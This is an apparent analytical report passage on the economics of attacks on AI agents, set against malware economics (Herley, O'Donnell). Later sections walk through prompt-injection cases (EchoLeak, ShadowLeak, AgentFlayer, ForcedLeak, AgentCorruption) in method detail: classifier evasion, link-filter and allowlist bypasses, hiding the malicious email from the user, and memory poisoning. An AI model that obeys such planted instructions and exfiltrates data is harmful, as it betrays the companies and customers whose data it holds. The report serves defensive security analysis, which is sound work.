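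O'Donnell's model assumes that a Mac and a Windows computer are worth the same. If a Mac is worth k times as much, the threshold becomes (1 − p)/(k + 1 − p). At these prices, with p still at 0.8, the threshold is a market share of between 4% and 8%, low enough to account for Flashback without any change in antivirus software. The comparison is rough, because the prices come from different markets and buyers may have paid more for Macs only because few sellers had any.

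This explanation fits more recent Mac malware better than a rise in market share does. Atomic Stealer, which its developers have rented to other criminals since 2023, is an infostealer, a program that copies saved passwords, browser cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. In 2025, attackers often spread it through web pages that told visitors to paste a command into the Mac's Terminal program, supposedly to install an app or fix a fault. A stolen wallet can be worth thousands of dollars, and no bank can reverse a cryptocurrency payment. Renting the malware also spares criminals most of the work of switching to Macs. Both changes would have made Macs more attractive to attackers even if Apple's market share had not grown.

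### Phones, and the difference openness makes

When Flashback appeared, Macs differed from Windows computers in market share, antivirus use and speed of patching. Phones make it easier to separate the effects of these differences. Android runs on most of the world's smartphones, and recent banking trojans such as Anatsa, RemControl and Godfather Tech are Android programs, as one would expect from its market share. SecurityWeek's *Don't Panic Over Latest Mac Malware Story* had predicted that criminals would target phones before Macs, because at least one mobile platform offered a larger market.

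But market share cannot explain why iPhones have had so much less of this malware than Android phones. Most smartphones in the United States are iPhones, and iPhones outnumber Macs many times over worldwide. If ordinary criminals chose platforms by number of users, they should have turned to iPhones long before they turned to Macs.

A more likely reason is how hard it is to get malware onto an iPhone. Android lets people install apps from any website after they accept a warning, whereas for most of the iPhone's history Apple has let ordinary users install apps only from its own store. Each iPhone app also runs in a sandbox, which keeps it away from other apps' data, and needs signed permission to use the phone's resources. In 2012, Farrow already considered the iPhone's system more secure than the Mac's. Apple made both devices, and the same people often owned both, so comparing them gives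 better evidence for the effect of openness than comparing Apple with Google.

iPhones are not impossible to break into. Spyware companies have sold governments the means to do it, but an attack that costs a great deal and risks exposure every time someone uses it makes sense only against a few valuable people. A thief who wants thousands of ordinary bank accounts needs something much cheaper.

Patching speed probably matters less for banking trojans than it did for Flashback. Apple sends updates directly to every iPhone it still supports, while many Android owners have to wait for their phone's manufacturer. However, the trojan used to rob people in Taiwan in 2026 relied on persuading victims to install an app and change a permission, which they could also have done on a fully updated phone. Control over app distribution would probably have helped more than faster patching, because the app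 came from outside Google's official store, though the Anatsa banking trojan has got into that store too.

O'Donnell told Computerwoche that his model might not predict attacks on phones, because a compromised phone has a different value from a compromised computer. Zitmo was an early example of this difference, because its makers targeted phones to get banks' security codes.

Agents that read mail from strangers are more like Android than the iPhone, because anyone can send them text without first passing a review like the App Store's.

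### Identical systems

*CyberInsecurity*, a 2003 paper by Dan Geer and six other security specialists, argued that Microsoft's dominance was itself a danger. Because nearly all computers ran the same software, they had the same flaws, and a single worm could disable them together. The paper compared this to a monoculture in farming, where a disease that kills one plant can kill the whole crop, and recommended more variety in software.

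O'Donnell's model leads to a similar conclusion about Windows, but for a different reason. In his model, criminals choose a popular platform because it has many potential victims. The monoculture argument is that once they find a flaw, an attack that works on one machine will work on the rest with no extra work. The shared banking platforms that made small American credit unions worth attacking are a smaller-scale example. Agents could be another example, as many companies build their products on the same few language models.

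The iPhone is also a monoculture, though, and a fairly safe one. When one company controls every copy of a system, it can repair them all at once. Apple did something like this with the Flashback trojan, releasing three updates within about a week that closed the flaw, removed the trojan and disabled Java. Uniformity can therefore help either attackers or defenders, depending partly on who acts faster.

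Popularity can also give a company a reason to improve its security. O'Donnell takes market share and protection as fixed, but *Malware and Market Share* (Arce, 2016) treats each as affecting the other. Attackers prefer the larger platform because malware spreads further there, and customers prefer the less vulnerable one. In the model's equilibrium, a platform's market share is the square root of its competitor's vulnerability divided by its own. A market leader must therefore keep spending more on security to hold its position. If that is right, a platform's growth need not make its users less safe, provided that customers can tell which product is more secure.

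### Herley's model of target density

O'Donnell's model ranks two targets but does not show whether attacking either would be profitable. Herley (2012) models profit in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* An attacker can choose among N people, of whom a share d, the target density, are viable, meaning that attacking them yields a net gain of G. Attacking anyone else costs the attacker C. Wealth alone does not make a person viable, because Herley counts an attack as a failure if the thief steals a bank password but cannot make an irreversible transfer.

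The attacker cannot see who is viable and has to guess from clues such as where people live or work. If the attacker pursues a share t of the viable people and a share f of the others, the expected profit is

N[d·t·G − (1 − d)·f·C]

An attacker who cannot tell people apart pursues the same share of both groups, so t equals f. The attack is then profitable only if the density d is greater than C/(G + C). With a gain of $2,000 and a cost of $20, d must be above 20/2,020, or about 1%.

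If an attacker targets 100,000 people and the density of victims is 2%, the 2,000 victims bring in $4 million and the attacker wastes $1.96 million on everyone else, for a profit of about $2 million. At a density of 0.5%, the 500 victims bring in only $1 million and the attacker wastes $1.99 million, so the scam loses almost $1 million even though the gain from each victim is the same.

Herley's answer to the question in his title is that an absurd story about West African riches puts off nearly everyone except the most gullible, who are also the most likely to pay. Sending the first email costs a scammer almost nothing, but everyone who replies needs a long correspondence, and those who back out before paying waste the scammer's time. Suppose, in the example with a density of 0.5%, a sillier story loses the scammer half of the viable victims but also 95% of the others. The remaining 250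 victims bring in $500,000, the scammer wastes about $100,000 on people who don't pay, and the loss becomes a profit of $400,000.

Better selection only partly makes up for a scarcity of viable people. Herley considers an attacker whose scoring method ranks a random viable person above a random non-viable one 90% of the time, and whose gain from a successful attack is nine times the cost of a failed one. When 10% of people are viable, the most profitable strategy is to attack 81.8% of the viable people, so 8.18% of the population become victims. If only 1% are viable, the attacker should pursue only about a third of them, or 0.34% of the population. The tenfold fall in density reduces the number of victims about 24-fold, because the attacker has to ignore many viable people who look too much like non-viable ones.

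The attacker also needs many past victims to learn which clues are useful, and cannot find enough of them when victim density is low. Herley suggests that some technically possible attacks are no economic threat for this reason. His figures come from assumed distributions rather than scammers' records, so they illustrate the effect but don't measure it. They probably overstate how well the attacker would do, because the model assumes that the attacker knows the density exactly and has no competitors.

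### When a wasted attempt costs almost nothing

The 1% threshold depends on the $20 the attacker loses on each unsuitable target. If that cost is zero, any density above zero makes each round of attacks profitable, and Herley offers spam as an approximate example. Text planted for AI agents seems closer to spam than to the Nigerian scam, though this is an inference from his model, not something he studied. When an agent with no useful access reads a hidden instruction, the attacker spends no time on it and usually never learns that it happened.

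If each such exposure cost a hundredth of a cent and a success still brought in $2,000, the necessary density would fall from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 20 million. The attacker would still have to recover the cost of preparing the campaign, but whether they did would depend on how many viable agents read the text, and very little on how many other agents did.

Some of the work could return later. An agent might follow the instruction and send a worthless file, and somebody would have to look through it to discover that. The scammer has the same problem with people who reply but never pay, although software can sort files with far less effort than a person needs to carry on a correspondence.

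Detection could be more expensive. Herley notes that attacks on millions of people are hard to hide and alert both defenders and rival criminals. Suppose a campaign expects to earn another $200,000 if nobody discovers it, and each exposure has a one-in-a-million chance of leading a vendor to block it everywhere. Each exposure then costs the attacker an average of 20 cents in lost future earnings, even if the agent has nothing to steal. At that cost, the campaign needs about 1 viable agent in 10,000. An attacker who expected to be caught more easily would do better to plant the text only where valuable agents were likely to read it, which would again require finding targets.

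## Microsoft 365 Copilot and other assistants that can read a company's data

An attacker looking for valuable agents could target Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that companies buy for employees who use Outlook, Word, Excel and Teams. When an employee asks it to summarize the week's mail or find out what the company agreed with a supplier, it searches the company's own data before answering. That data includes the employee's email, so anyone can add to it by sending the employee a message.

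### What Copilot can reach

When an employee asks a question, software searches the employee's mail, calendar, chats and meeting records and the company's shared files, then gives the language model the passages that look most relevant. In April 2026 Microsoft told investors that the data behind this search exceeded 17 exabytes (17 billion gigabytes) and that customers were adding billions of emails, documents and chats every day.

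Copilot inherits the permissions of the employee using it, so it can retrieve only what that employee may open. For example, it cannot retrieve payroll files for an office manager who has no access to the payroll folder.

Many employees can open far more files than they realize. Suppose that in 2019 somebody in human resources shared the salary spreadsheet with a colleague through a link that worked for everyone in the company, because that was quicker than entering a name, and then forgot about it. The mistake did little harm for years because hardly anyone knew the file existed. But an employee who uses Copilot can find a file without knowing it exists, because the search can return anything the employee has permission to open.

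Over-sharing of this kind raises the target density. When everyone in a company of 1,000 can open the salary spreadsheet, an attacker can get it through any employee's assistant, including a new trainee's. If only ten people could open it, the attacker would have to reach one of those ten, and might not know who they are.

Inherited permissions also conflict with the rule, relayed by David C, that an agent should have no more privileges than the sender of the message it is processing. This is because Copilot processes a stranger's email with the full permissions of the employee who received it.

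Copilot can also do more with its access than it could when employees mainly used it to ask questions. In April 2026, Microsoft made "Agent Mode" the default in Word, Excel and PowerPoint. By July, it had released Cowork, which completes multi-step tasks, and introduced agents that keep running with no user present.

### Seats sold and seats in use

A paid seat is a license for one employee. In January 2026, Microsoft disclosed for the first time how many Copilot seats it had sold. It reported 15 million, compared with more than 450 million paid seats for Microsoft 365 as a whole. It has not given an exact Microsoft 365 total since. *Azure Tops $100 Billion As Microsoft Reports FY26 Q4 Results* (Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, 2026) estimates 464 million for June from the reported growth rate, and *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results* (Redmond, 2026) gives 470 million for September. The March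 figure below is the midpoint between the December and June figures.

| Quarter ended | Paid Copilot seats | Paid Microsoft 365 seats | Share with Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 15 million | over 450 million | 3.3% |
| March 2026 | over 20 million | about 457 million | 4.4% |
| June 2026 | over 30 million | about 464 million | 6.5% |
| September 2026 | no new figure | about 470 million | at least 6.4%, if customers kept their June seats |

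Redmond's figure is consistent with Microsoft's own statements. *Microsoft 365 Exceeds 450 Million Commercial Paid Seats* (Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, 2026) gives 446 million seats for September 2025, and the 5% growth that Microsoft reported a year later would bring that to 468 million. In October 2026, Microsoft gave only growth rates for Copilot (Millward, *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*, 2026). The share of office workers with Copilot is probably higher than the table suggests, because the total includes frontline staff, such as shop workers, who have less use for it.

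The seats are also unevenly spread. Accenture alone has more than 740,000, and the advertising company Publicis bought over 95,000 for nearly all its employees. An attacker who emailed Microsoft 365 users at random would reach someone with a paid Copilot seat about one time in 16, but almost every time at Publicis. Microsoft names large customers like these on its earnings calls, so attackers can easily find them.

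Microsoft does not say how many people use the seats it sells. In July 2026 it reported that average weekly engagement was on par with Outlook and Teams, and that customers were taking days instead of months to reach "high usage", which it defines as more than 80% of a customer's users being active in a given month. It did not say how many customers had reached that level. If all of them had, 30 million seats would mean at least 24 million monthly users, but the real number could be much lower.

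The *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) adds that daily users grew by nearly 50% in the September quarter and more than fivefold in a year. But Microsoft had just merged its business and consumer versions of Copilot, so these figures may include people whose Copilot has no access to company data.

Companies have probably bought more Copilot seats than they use, and an attacker gains nothing from an unused seat. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros points out that large deals tend to close in the last quarter of Microsoft's financial year, when customers can get discounts on products the company wants to promote. Some buyers also need months to assign the seats they have bought. Microsoft has counted 50 billion audited Copilot interactions, but many of them are automated, so the count doesn't show how many seats are in use.

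The paid seat total also excludes consumer subscriptions and people who use Copilot Chat, a version available to Microsoft 365 subscribers without the extra license (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats*). Microsoft says Copilot Chat has several times as many business users, but it generally can't search a company's files in the same way.

Since early 2025, Google has included Gemini in the ordinary business subscriptions to Workspace, its competitor to Microsoft 365, so there are no separate seats to count. Gemini may be available to a much larger share of Google's customers than Copilot is to Microsoft's, but many Workspace users never chose to have an assistant and may not use it. ChatGPT can read company data when users or administrators connect it to services such as Gmail.

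### How EchoLeak worked

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security startup Aim Security, told Microsoft that they could steal data from Copilot with a single email. They published the attack in June as EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) described it as the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent.

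Microsoft used a classifier to keep prompt injections from reaching the model. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how researchers got past it by writing the instructions as if they were meant for the human recipient, without mentioning AI or Copilot.

The email then sat in the mailbox until Copilot's search retrieved it. To make that more likely, the researchers filled it with sections on subjects employees often ask about, such as onboarding and leave of absence, and put the instructions in each one. When an employee asked Copilot about leave, the search could return the attacker's section along with the company's policy.

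The instructions were for the model to pick out the most sensitive information in its context and include it in a web address on the attacker's server. Copilot was supposed to remove links to outside sites from its answers, but Willison explained that the filter covered only the best-known way of writing a link in Markdown, the formatting language the model uses. The researchers used a less common one. They did the same with an image, which a browser loads automatically, so the user didn't have to click a link.

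As a further safeguard, the employee's browser would load images only from approved sites, which should have kept it from contacting the attacker's server. But the approved sites included part of Microsoft Teams, where one address would forward requests to any other site. The browser could therefore request the image through Teams, and the request would carry the stolen information to the attacker. The researchers also instructed Copilot not to mention the email in its answer, supposedly for compliance reasons, so the employee would have no obvious sign that anything was wrong.

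The term "zero-click" is slightly misleading. The employee had to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email, though they did not have to open the email or click on anything. The attacker could not choose the question, so could not fully control what was in the model's context when the instructions took effect. An employee who asked about parental leave might expose some personnel records, but probably not the terms of a planned merger.

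In *EchoLeak*, a case study of the attack, Reddy and Gujral (2025) list four failed safeguards: the injection classifier, the link filter, the handling of images and the list of approved sites. The last three failures were fairly ordinary software mistakes, which developers can fix completely once they know about them. The classifier is harder to fix because attackers can phrase an instruction in endless ways. Reddy and Gujral's proposed defenses include provenance-based access control, which limits what an assistant may do based on the origin of the text it is acting on. Under such a system, an outside email could not cause Copilot to send out an internal document, even if the model tried to follow the email's instructions.

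Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, and the US government's National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Both ratings are for a flaw that an attacker could exploit remotely, without an account and without any action by the user.

Microsoft reported no known exploitation against customers. Its report is better evidence than most victims could provide, because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers and the stolen data would have passed through a Microsoft address. The report isn't conclusive, because the attack was designed to look like normal activity and Microsoft had an interest in reporting that nothing had happened.

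### Similar flaws before and after

Copilot had a similar flaw before EchoLeak. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes one from February 2024, in which an email caused Copilot to search the user's inbox and hide what it found in a link, using invisible characters. The attacker received the data only if the user clicked the link. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024, six months before Aim Labs reported EchoLeak.

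Other companies' assistants have had the same problem. In June 2025 researchers reported ShadowLeak, which affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. Hidden text in an email instructed the agent to find sensitive information in the inbox and visit a web address containing it. The request came from OpenAI's servers, where the victim's employer could not see it, whereas EchoLeak's final request came from the employee's own browser, so the company could in principle have spotted it on its network. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August, and there is no evidence that criminals used it.

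Flaws of this kind have persisted. Another, SearchLeak, became public in June 2026, a year after the EchoLeak fix, but it works only if the victim clicks. That gives the victim a chance to become suspicious, which lowers the success rate. If one employee in 20 clicked, a criminal would need to send 20 times as many emails to steal the same amount as with an otherwise identical zero-click attack. Phishers already accept similar odds, so the need for a click would not rule out a campaign, but it would remove one of the main advantages of attacking an assistant over phishing its user.

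### What the stolen data is worth

Extortion is one way to make money from company files. In 2023 the Clop gang used a flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer program, to steal data from more than 2,000 organisations and then threatened to publish it. The gang didn't need to encrypt anyone's computers to get paid. Coveware, which negotiates with extortionists for victims, estimated that the gang would earn between $75 million and $100 million, mostly from a few victims who paid very large sums.

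Clop copied files in bulk, whereas EchoLeak sent information out inside a web address, which can usually hold only a few thousand characters. At 2,000 characters per request, a 10-megabyte spreadsheet would take about 5,000 requests. An attacker might get an embarrassing paragraph this way, but would struggle to convince a company that its archives were about to appear online. An agent that can attach files to outgoing emails would be far more useful to an extortionist.

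A password, though, easily fits in a web address. Employees send each other passwords by email and chat. Criminals known as access brokers sell working logins for company networks, often for a few hundred to a few thousand dollars. The attacker would still have to test each stolen password, and many would be out of date or need a second factor.

Fraud based on the contents of a mailbox is probably the best fit. In business email compromise, a criminal learns that a company is about to pay a supplier and sends a message with new bank details. The FBI received about 21,000 complaints about such fraud in 2024, with reported losses of $2.8 billion, or roughly $130,000 per complaint. These figures measure what victims lost rather than what criminals kept, and they are less likely to include small or unsuccessful attempts. The supplier's name, the amount and the due date fit in less than a line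 of text and could be enough to make a false invoice convincing.

Criminals may not need an assistant to find this information. A thief with a stolen mailbox login can search for "invoice" and find unpaid invoices within minutes. The thief can also reply in existing conversations from the employee's real address, and keep reading the mail until somebody changes the password. An EchoLeak-style attack gives the criminal one fragment of information, which the criminal cannot choose precisely, and no ability to send mail as the employee.

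Copilot is more useful to a thief for searching a company's shared files than for searching a mailbox. A large company may have millions of documents with unhelpful names, perhaps in a language the thief doesn't read, and Copilot can find the relevant ones from a plain description. This makes injection more attractive, but it also makes stolen logins more valuable, because a thief who has the login of an employee with a Copilot seat can often use Copilot too, and can ask follow-up questions.

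Labor matters more when there are many victims. If a criminal spends half an hour on each stolen mailbox, 1,000 mailboxes take 500 hours. With a prompt injection, each victim's assistant does the searching, and the victim's employer pays for the computing. This saving probably matters less now than it did a few years ago, because criminals can now use their own language models to sort through stolen mail.

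Prompt injection gives attackers a way in that does not depend on fooling a person, so nobody has to type a password into a fake page or approve a login. But ordinary phishing can reach the same Microsoft 365 users, including the 93% or so without a paid Copilot seat. This gives some support to Proofpoint's suggestion that attackers have little reason to switch, though the argument is weaker at companies that have made their logins hard to phish and have given Copilot to everyone.

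### One company can fix every copy

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak by changing Copilot on its own servers, so the fix applied to every customer without them having to install anything. A criminal who had been using the flaw would have lost every target the same day.

Fixing a flaw quickly would be especially effective against attacks that have to wait for the user to ask a question. Suppose a criminal sends out many emails like the one in EchoLeak, and each day 2% of the recipients who haven't yet done so ask Copilot a question that brings the email up. About 6% of the emails will have produced an exposure if Microsoft fixes the flaw after three days, and about 95% if it takes 150 days. The 2% is an assumption, but any attack that relies on employees happening to ask the right question will lose most of its exposures if the vendor responds within days. Microsoft also hosts the mail of most Copilot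 customers, so it can remove copies of a malicious email that have already arrived.

However, Microsoft has not shown that it can work this quickly. TechSpot's *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent* reports that EchoLeak took nearly five months to fix, which Aim Security's co-founder Adir Gruss considered very long for a flaw of this type. Microsoft first tried and failed to block the attack's routes through the affected apps. It had a fix ready in April 2025 but delayed it after finding more vulnerabilities in May. The similar Copilot flaw of 2024 also took about five months to fix, and ShadowLeak took about two.

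Researchers had reported these flaws privately, and there was no sign that criminals knew of them. A company under attack would have more reason to hurry, as Apple did once Flashback was spreading. Microsoft could also switch off a feature, such as images in Copilot's answers, while its engineers worked on a proper repair. That might not always be enough, since Microsoft failed to contain EchoLeak early on.

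The vendor also has to notice an attack before it can respond. Microsoft has many chances to catch an email sent to a million mailboxes, but it may never notice 20 carefully written emails sent to one company's finance department. Central control therefore works better against mass campaigns than against spies or thieves who choose their victims individually, and those attackers have the most to gain from a company's confidential files.

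Fixing one route at a time also leaves the inherited permissions in place for the next attack. In October 2026 Microsoft described its approach to agent security as separating "intelligence from authority", with software outside the model enforcing permissions and containment. It announced tools that limit an agent's access to what each task requires, and some customers are trying them out. With limits like these, an assistant answering a question about parental leave would have no access to the salary spreadsheet, even if someone had shared it with the whole company.

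## Business agents that act on incoming email, tickets and webhooks

An email like the one in EchoLeak has no effect until an employee asks Copilot a question that makes it retrieve the email. Many companies also run agents that start automatically whenever a message arrives. These agents answer customers, sort support requests and pass sales inquiries to the right colleague, so reading messages from strangers is their main task.

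### From incoming message to reply

Suppose a software company has an agent answer its support email, and a customer writes that she has paid an invoice twice. The mail service notifies the agent platform through a webhook, an automatic message that one program sends another when an event occurs. The platform starts the agent and gives the language model the company's standing instructions, followed by the customer's email. The model chooses a tool, such as a customer database search, and the platform runs it under a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person and uses a password or key that the company stored when it set up the agent. After reading the result, the model may call more tools, perhaps one that issues a refund, and then writes a reply for the platform to send. Nobody at the company has to see any of this unless the agent refers the case to an employee.

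Support tickets and website forms can start an agent in the same way, as can bug reports in a code repository.

Copilot is limited to one employee's permissions, but a support agent's service account must have access to the records of every customer who might write in. A stranger's email therefore reaches an agent that can look up any customer. The account may well lack access to payroll files or merger plans, but an attacker can guess fairly accurately what it can access.

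The attacker also decides when the agent reads the email. Microsoft may fix the flaw that a malicious email exploits before Copilot retrieves the email. An event-triggered agent reads every email within minutes of arrival, so a campaign could be over before the vendor knew about it. Attackers can easily find these agents because companies publish their support addresses on their websites.

If an email fails, the attacker can send another. But unless the attacker can learn from each failure, retrying helps much less than it would if attempts were independent, because an agent that resists one phrasing tends to resist similar ones. If each email had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one of 20 would succeed in 64% of cases. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 without extra safeguards, 200 attempts were about as likely to produce a success as eight independent ones would have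 been.

No user is watching an event-triggered agent, so the attacker doesn't have to hide anything from an employee reading its answer. The agent leaves traces in logs and the sent-mail folder, but they only help if someone checks them.

### A copy of McKinsey's customer-service agent

In October 2024 Microsoft released a video about an agent that the consulting firm McKinsey had built with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making agents without code. The agent watched an inbox for client requests, looked up each client's earlier projects, chose a suitable consultant and emailed that person the details. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, built a simplified copy, and Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* (2025) describes an attack on it. Any email to the inbox would start the copy, which had a file matching customers with their support representatives, and tools for sending email and retrieving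 records from Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer database.

The researchers used the agent's replies to learn how it worked. They sent one email asking it to name its information sources and another asking it to list its tools. The agent answered both, and its list included an internal Copilot Studio search tool. The researchers then used these names to write precise instructions for the agent to send them the contents of the file, and then customer records from Salesforce. The data arrived in their inbox without anyone at the imaginary company clicking on anything.

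The email that came back held only dozens of customer records, as many as would fit, although Zenity Labs calls this the theft of the entire customer database. Zenity Labs estimates that the agent could leak about 100 rows of a file at a time. If the same limit applied to customer records, stealing a database of 50,000 customers would take 500 emails. A criminal could easily automate that, but 500 long replies to one outside address would stand out to a company that monitored its agent's mail.

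Unlike EchoLeak, this attack needed no trick to get the data out, because the agent's own email tool was enough.

Zenity reported the flaw on February 21, 2025. Microsoft rated it critical, fixed it on April 24 and paid an $8,000 bounty. Judging by Zenity's tests, the fix was mainly a classifier that recognized the emails Zenity had used. Zenity warns that attackers can find other phrasings.

McKinsey's real agent may have had protections that the copy lacked. Office 365 IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) describes this report as sobering, though it says security researchers' reports instinctively arouse suspicion because so many are overhyped. While promoting a product for Copilot Studio, Zenity later described its demonstration agent as misconfigured because anonymous people could trigger it and it had privileged permissions. Zenity Labs advises companies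 to specify exactly which addresses can start an agent, but that would be awkward for a customer-service inbox, which has to accept mail from unknown senders.

Restricting the agent's email tool to internal addresses would have interfered less with its work, since its job was to write to the firm's own staff. Willison considers the ability to send data out to be generally the easiest part of his "lethal trifecta" to remove. However, an agent that answers customers has to write to outside addresses, so the company would have to restrict what the agent can look up instead, for instance to the records of the customer who sent the email.

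### ForcedLeak and the website form

On July 28, 2025, the security firm Noma Security reported a flaw, which it named ForcedLeak, in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents. The Hacker News (2025) gives its severity as 9.4 out of 10 and reports that it affected any organisation that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead. Potential customers enter their details in a Web-to-Lead form on a company's website, and Salesforce stores each submission as a sales lead. Noma put its instructions for the agent in the form's description field. According to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025), that field accepts up to 42,000 characters, far more than an inquiry needs.

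As Apostol (2025) explains in *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Exposed CRM Data*, the instructions submitted through the form took effect only when an employee had the agent process the lead. In this respect ForcedLeak was closer to EchoLeak than to the attack on the Copilot Studio agent. But sales staff routinely deal with new leads, whereas an EchoLeak attacker might wait months for someone to ask Copilot about parental leave.

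The agent then collected customer data and put it in the web address of an image, so that loading the image sent the data outside the company. Salesforce had a list of approved sites meant to prevent this, but one domain on the list had expired, and anyone could register it for $5, according to *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026).

Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* reports that Salesforce had recovered the domain and begun enforcing a list of trusted addresses for Agentforce by September 8, six weeks after Noma's report. The flaw became public on September 25. The fix blocked the agent from sending data to addresses not on the list, but did not stop it from following instructions in a form.

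CSO Online (2026) reported in April that another firm, Capsule Security, had found ways to steal data through forms on Copilot Studio and Agentforce. In the Agentforce attack, according to Claw Times, an anonymous entry in a public lead form was enough to make the agent retrieve customer records. Microsoft had blocked Zenity's attack a year earlier, and Salesforce had fixed ForcedLeak seven months earlier. A criminal with tools for this kind of attack would have had to adapt them after each fix, but could have kept using them.

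### When one agent opens the way to the rest

Each of these attacks gave the attacker only what a single agent could reach. On October 8, 2026, Zenity Labs published AgentCorruption, an attack on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, which is a service from Amazon Web Services (AWS) for running agents. The attack used one agent to gain access to every other agent that a company ran in the same account and region (a geographic group of AWS data centers).

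*AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes how researchers extracted AWS credentials from an AgentCore agent. Each AgentCore agent runs in its own small virtual machine, where an internal service issues temporary credentials for using other parts of AWS. The researchers built a simple agent with a tool for making web requests. In an ordinary chat, they asked it to fetch those credentials and send them to a server they controlled, and it did. The credentials also worked on the researchers' own computer, so they could use them without going through the agent.

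The agent's role, the set of permissions that came with the credentials, determined what the researchers could do next. AgentCore's default role let them find all the other agents in the region, download their source code, read their users' private conversations and retrieve the stored keys those agents used to log in to outside services. They could also run internal agents that were not meant to be public.

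The researchers typed their request into the chat themselves, so this was direct injection, unlike the attacks by email and web form. An attacker could presumably email the same request to an agent that reads its own mail and can make web requests, but Zenity didn't demonstrate this.

The default role also let the researchers edit other agents' long-term memory. They added entries telling each agent to visit a web address before every answer and follow the instructions there. The stolen credentials expire within hours, but the altered memory remains, and the attacker can change the instructions at that address at any time. The Zeus malware gave criminals similar ongoing control over infected computers.

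AWS disputes that this was a vulnerability and calls it "expected and documented behavior". Zenity reported the role in January 2026. In February, AWS made the credentials harder to extract from newly deployed agents, and sometime between June 22 and September 29 it narrowed the default role. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, separately found over-broad permissions in the roles that AgentCore's starter toolkit creates. SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock ‘Agent God Mode’* dates that finding to April 8 and quotes AWS's reply that such roles "should never be used in a production system". AWS is right that customers can write narrower roles, and a customer who had done so would have lost only the compromised agent. But defaults matter to an attacker looking for many victims, because busy developers tend to leave them unchanged.

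Pooled credentials make each successful attack more valuable. Suppose a company runs 20 agents, each with a different login that a criminal could sell for $500, and only one of the agents talks to the public. Hijacking that agent is worth $500 if it can use only its own login, but $10,000 if the agents share a role that can read all the logins. An attacker who spends $10 per attempt would break even by succeeding once in 50 attempts in the first case and once in 1,000 in the second. With the shared role, an agent that only gives out opening hours exposes the same logins as one that handles refunds.

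Pooling also strengthens the effect of adoption. If twice as many companies use agents, an attacker has twice as many targets. If each company also runs twice as many agents with shared permissions, each successful attack could yield up to twice as much, so the total takings could be up to four times as large. In practice the increase would be smaller, because several agents often use the same login.

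### The Salesloft Drift thefts

Criminals have already stolen agents' credentials on a large scale without using prompt injection. Drift is a chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors and pass promising ones to sales. Its owner, Salesloft, stored access tokens that let a program into its customers' other systems, above all their Salesforce databases, without a password.

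The security firm Mandiant, which investigated for Salesloft, found that intruders had access to the company's GitHub account between March and June 2025. They then got into Drift's AWS environment and took the tokens. The intruders used the tokens to copy data from customers' Salesforce databases from August 8 to at least August 18. Google, which owns Mandiant, estimated that the thefts could have affected more than 700 organisations. The victims included the security companies Cloudflare, Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on August 20.

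Google found that the thieves searched the copied records for more credentials, such as AWS keys and passwords, which customers often paste into support tickets. Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen data and replaced them all. This suggests that the credentials in a customer database can be worth more to criminals than the names and telephone numbers, which makes the databases behind Copilot Studio and Agentforce agents more attractive too.

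The thefts are good evidence that criminals want what agents hold, but weaker evidence that they will turn to prompt injection to get it. A stolen token works every time. If injecting instructions into a company's agent worked 10% of the time, an attacker would have needed to reach 7,000 agents to rob 700 companies. As long as vendors keep hundreds of customers' tokens in one place, breaking into the vendor may be more efficient.

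On the other hand, the intrusion took months and considerable skill, and revoking the tokens ended it in a day. Few vendors hold so many tokens, and those that do have been warned. An attacker can email a support address quickly and without much skill, and the company can't protect itself against that by replacing a password.

It is unclear how much the thieves earned. In October 2025 a group that claimed responsibility for thefts from Salesforce customers threatened to publish the stolen data unless it received a ransom. Salesforce refused to pay, though individual victims may have decided differently.

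### How many stages recorded attacks have reached

Brodt and colleagues, who include the security writer Bruce Schneier, argue that prompt injection has become a way of delivering malware, which they call promptware. They divide an attack into seven stages:

1. The attacker gets instructions into the model's input.
2. The instructions overcome the model's training to refuse them.
3. The model explores what it has access to.
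4. The instructions survive into later sessions.
5. The attacker sends new instructions from outside.
6. The attack spreads to other agents, users or systems.
7. The agent does what the attacker wanted, such as sending out data.

An attack can skip stages. Brodt and colleagues counted how many stages the attack reached in each of 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026.

| Period | Cases | Two or three stages | Four stages | Five stages |
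|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| Total | 36 | 14 | 13 | 9 |

By this count, 22 of the 36 cases reached four or five stages (the paper's abstract gives at least 21), and none reached six. The proportion reaching at least four stages rose from 7 of 12 in 2024 to 15 of 21 in the latest period, a small change given so few cases. Most of the cases are demonstrations by researchers, who have reason to attempt something more elaborate than the last published attack. The trend is therefore better evidence of what is possible than of what criminals do.

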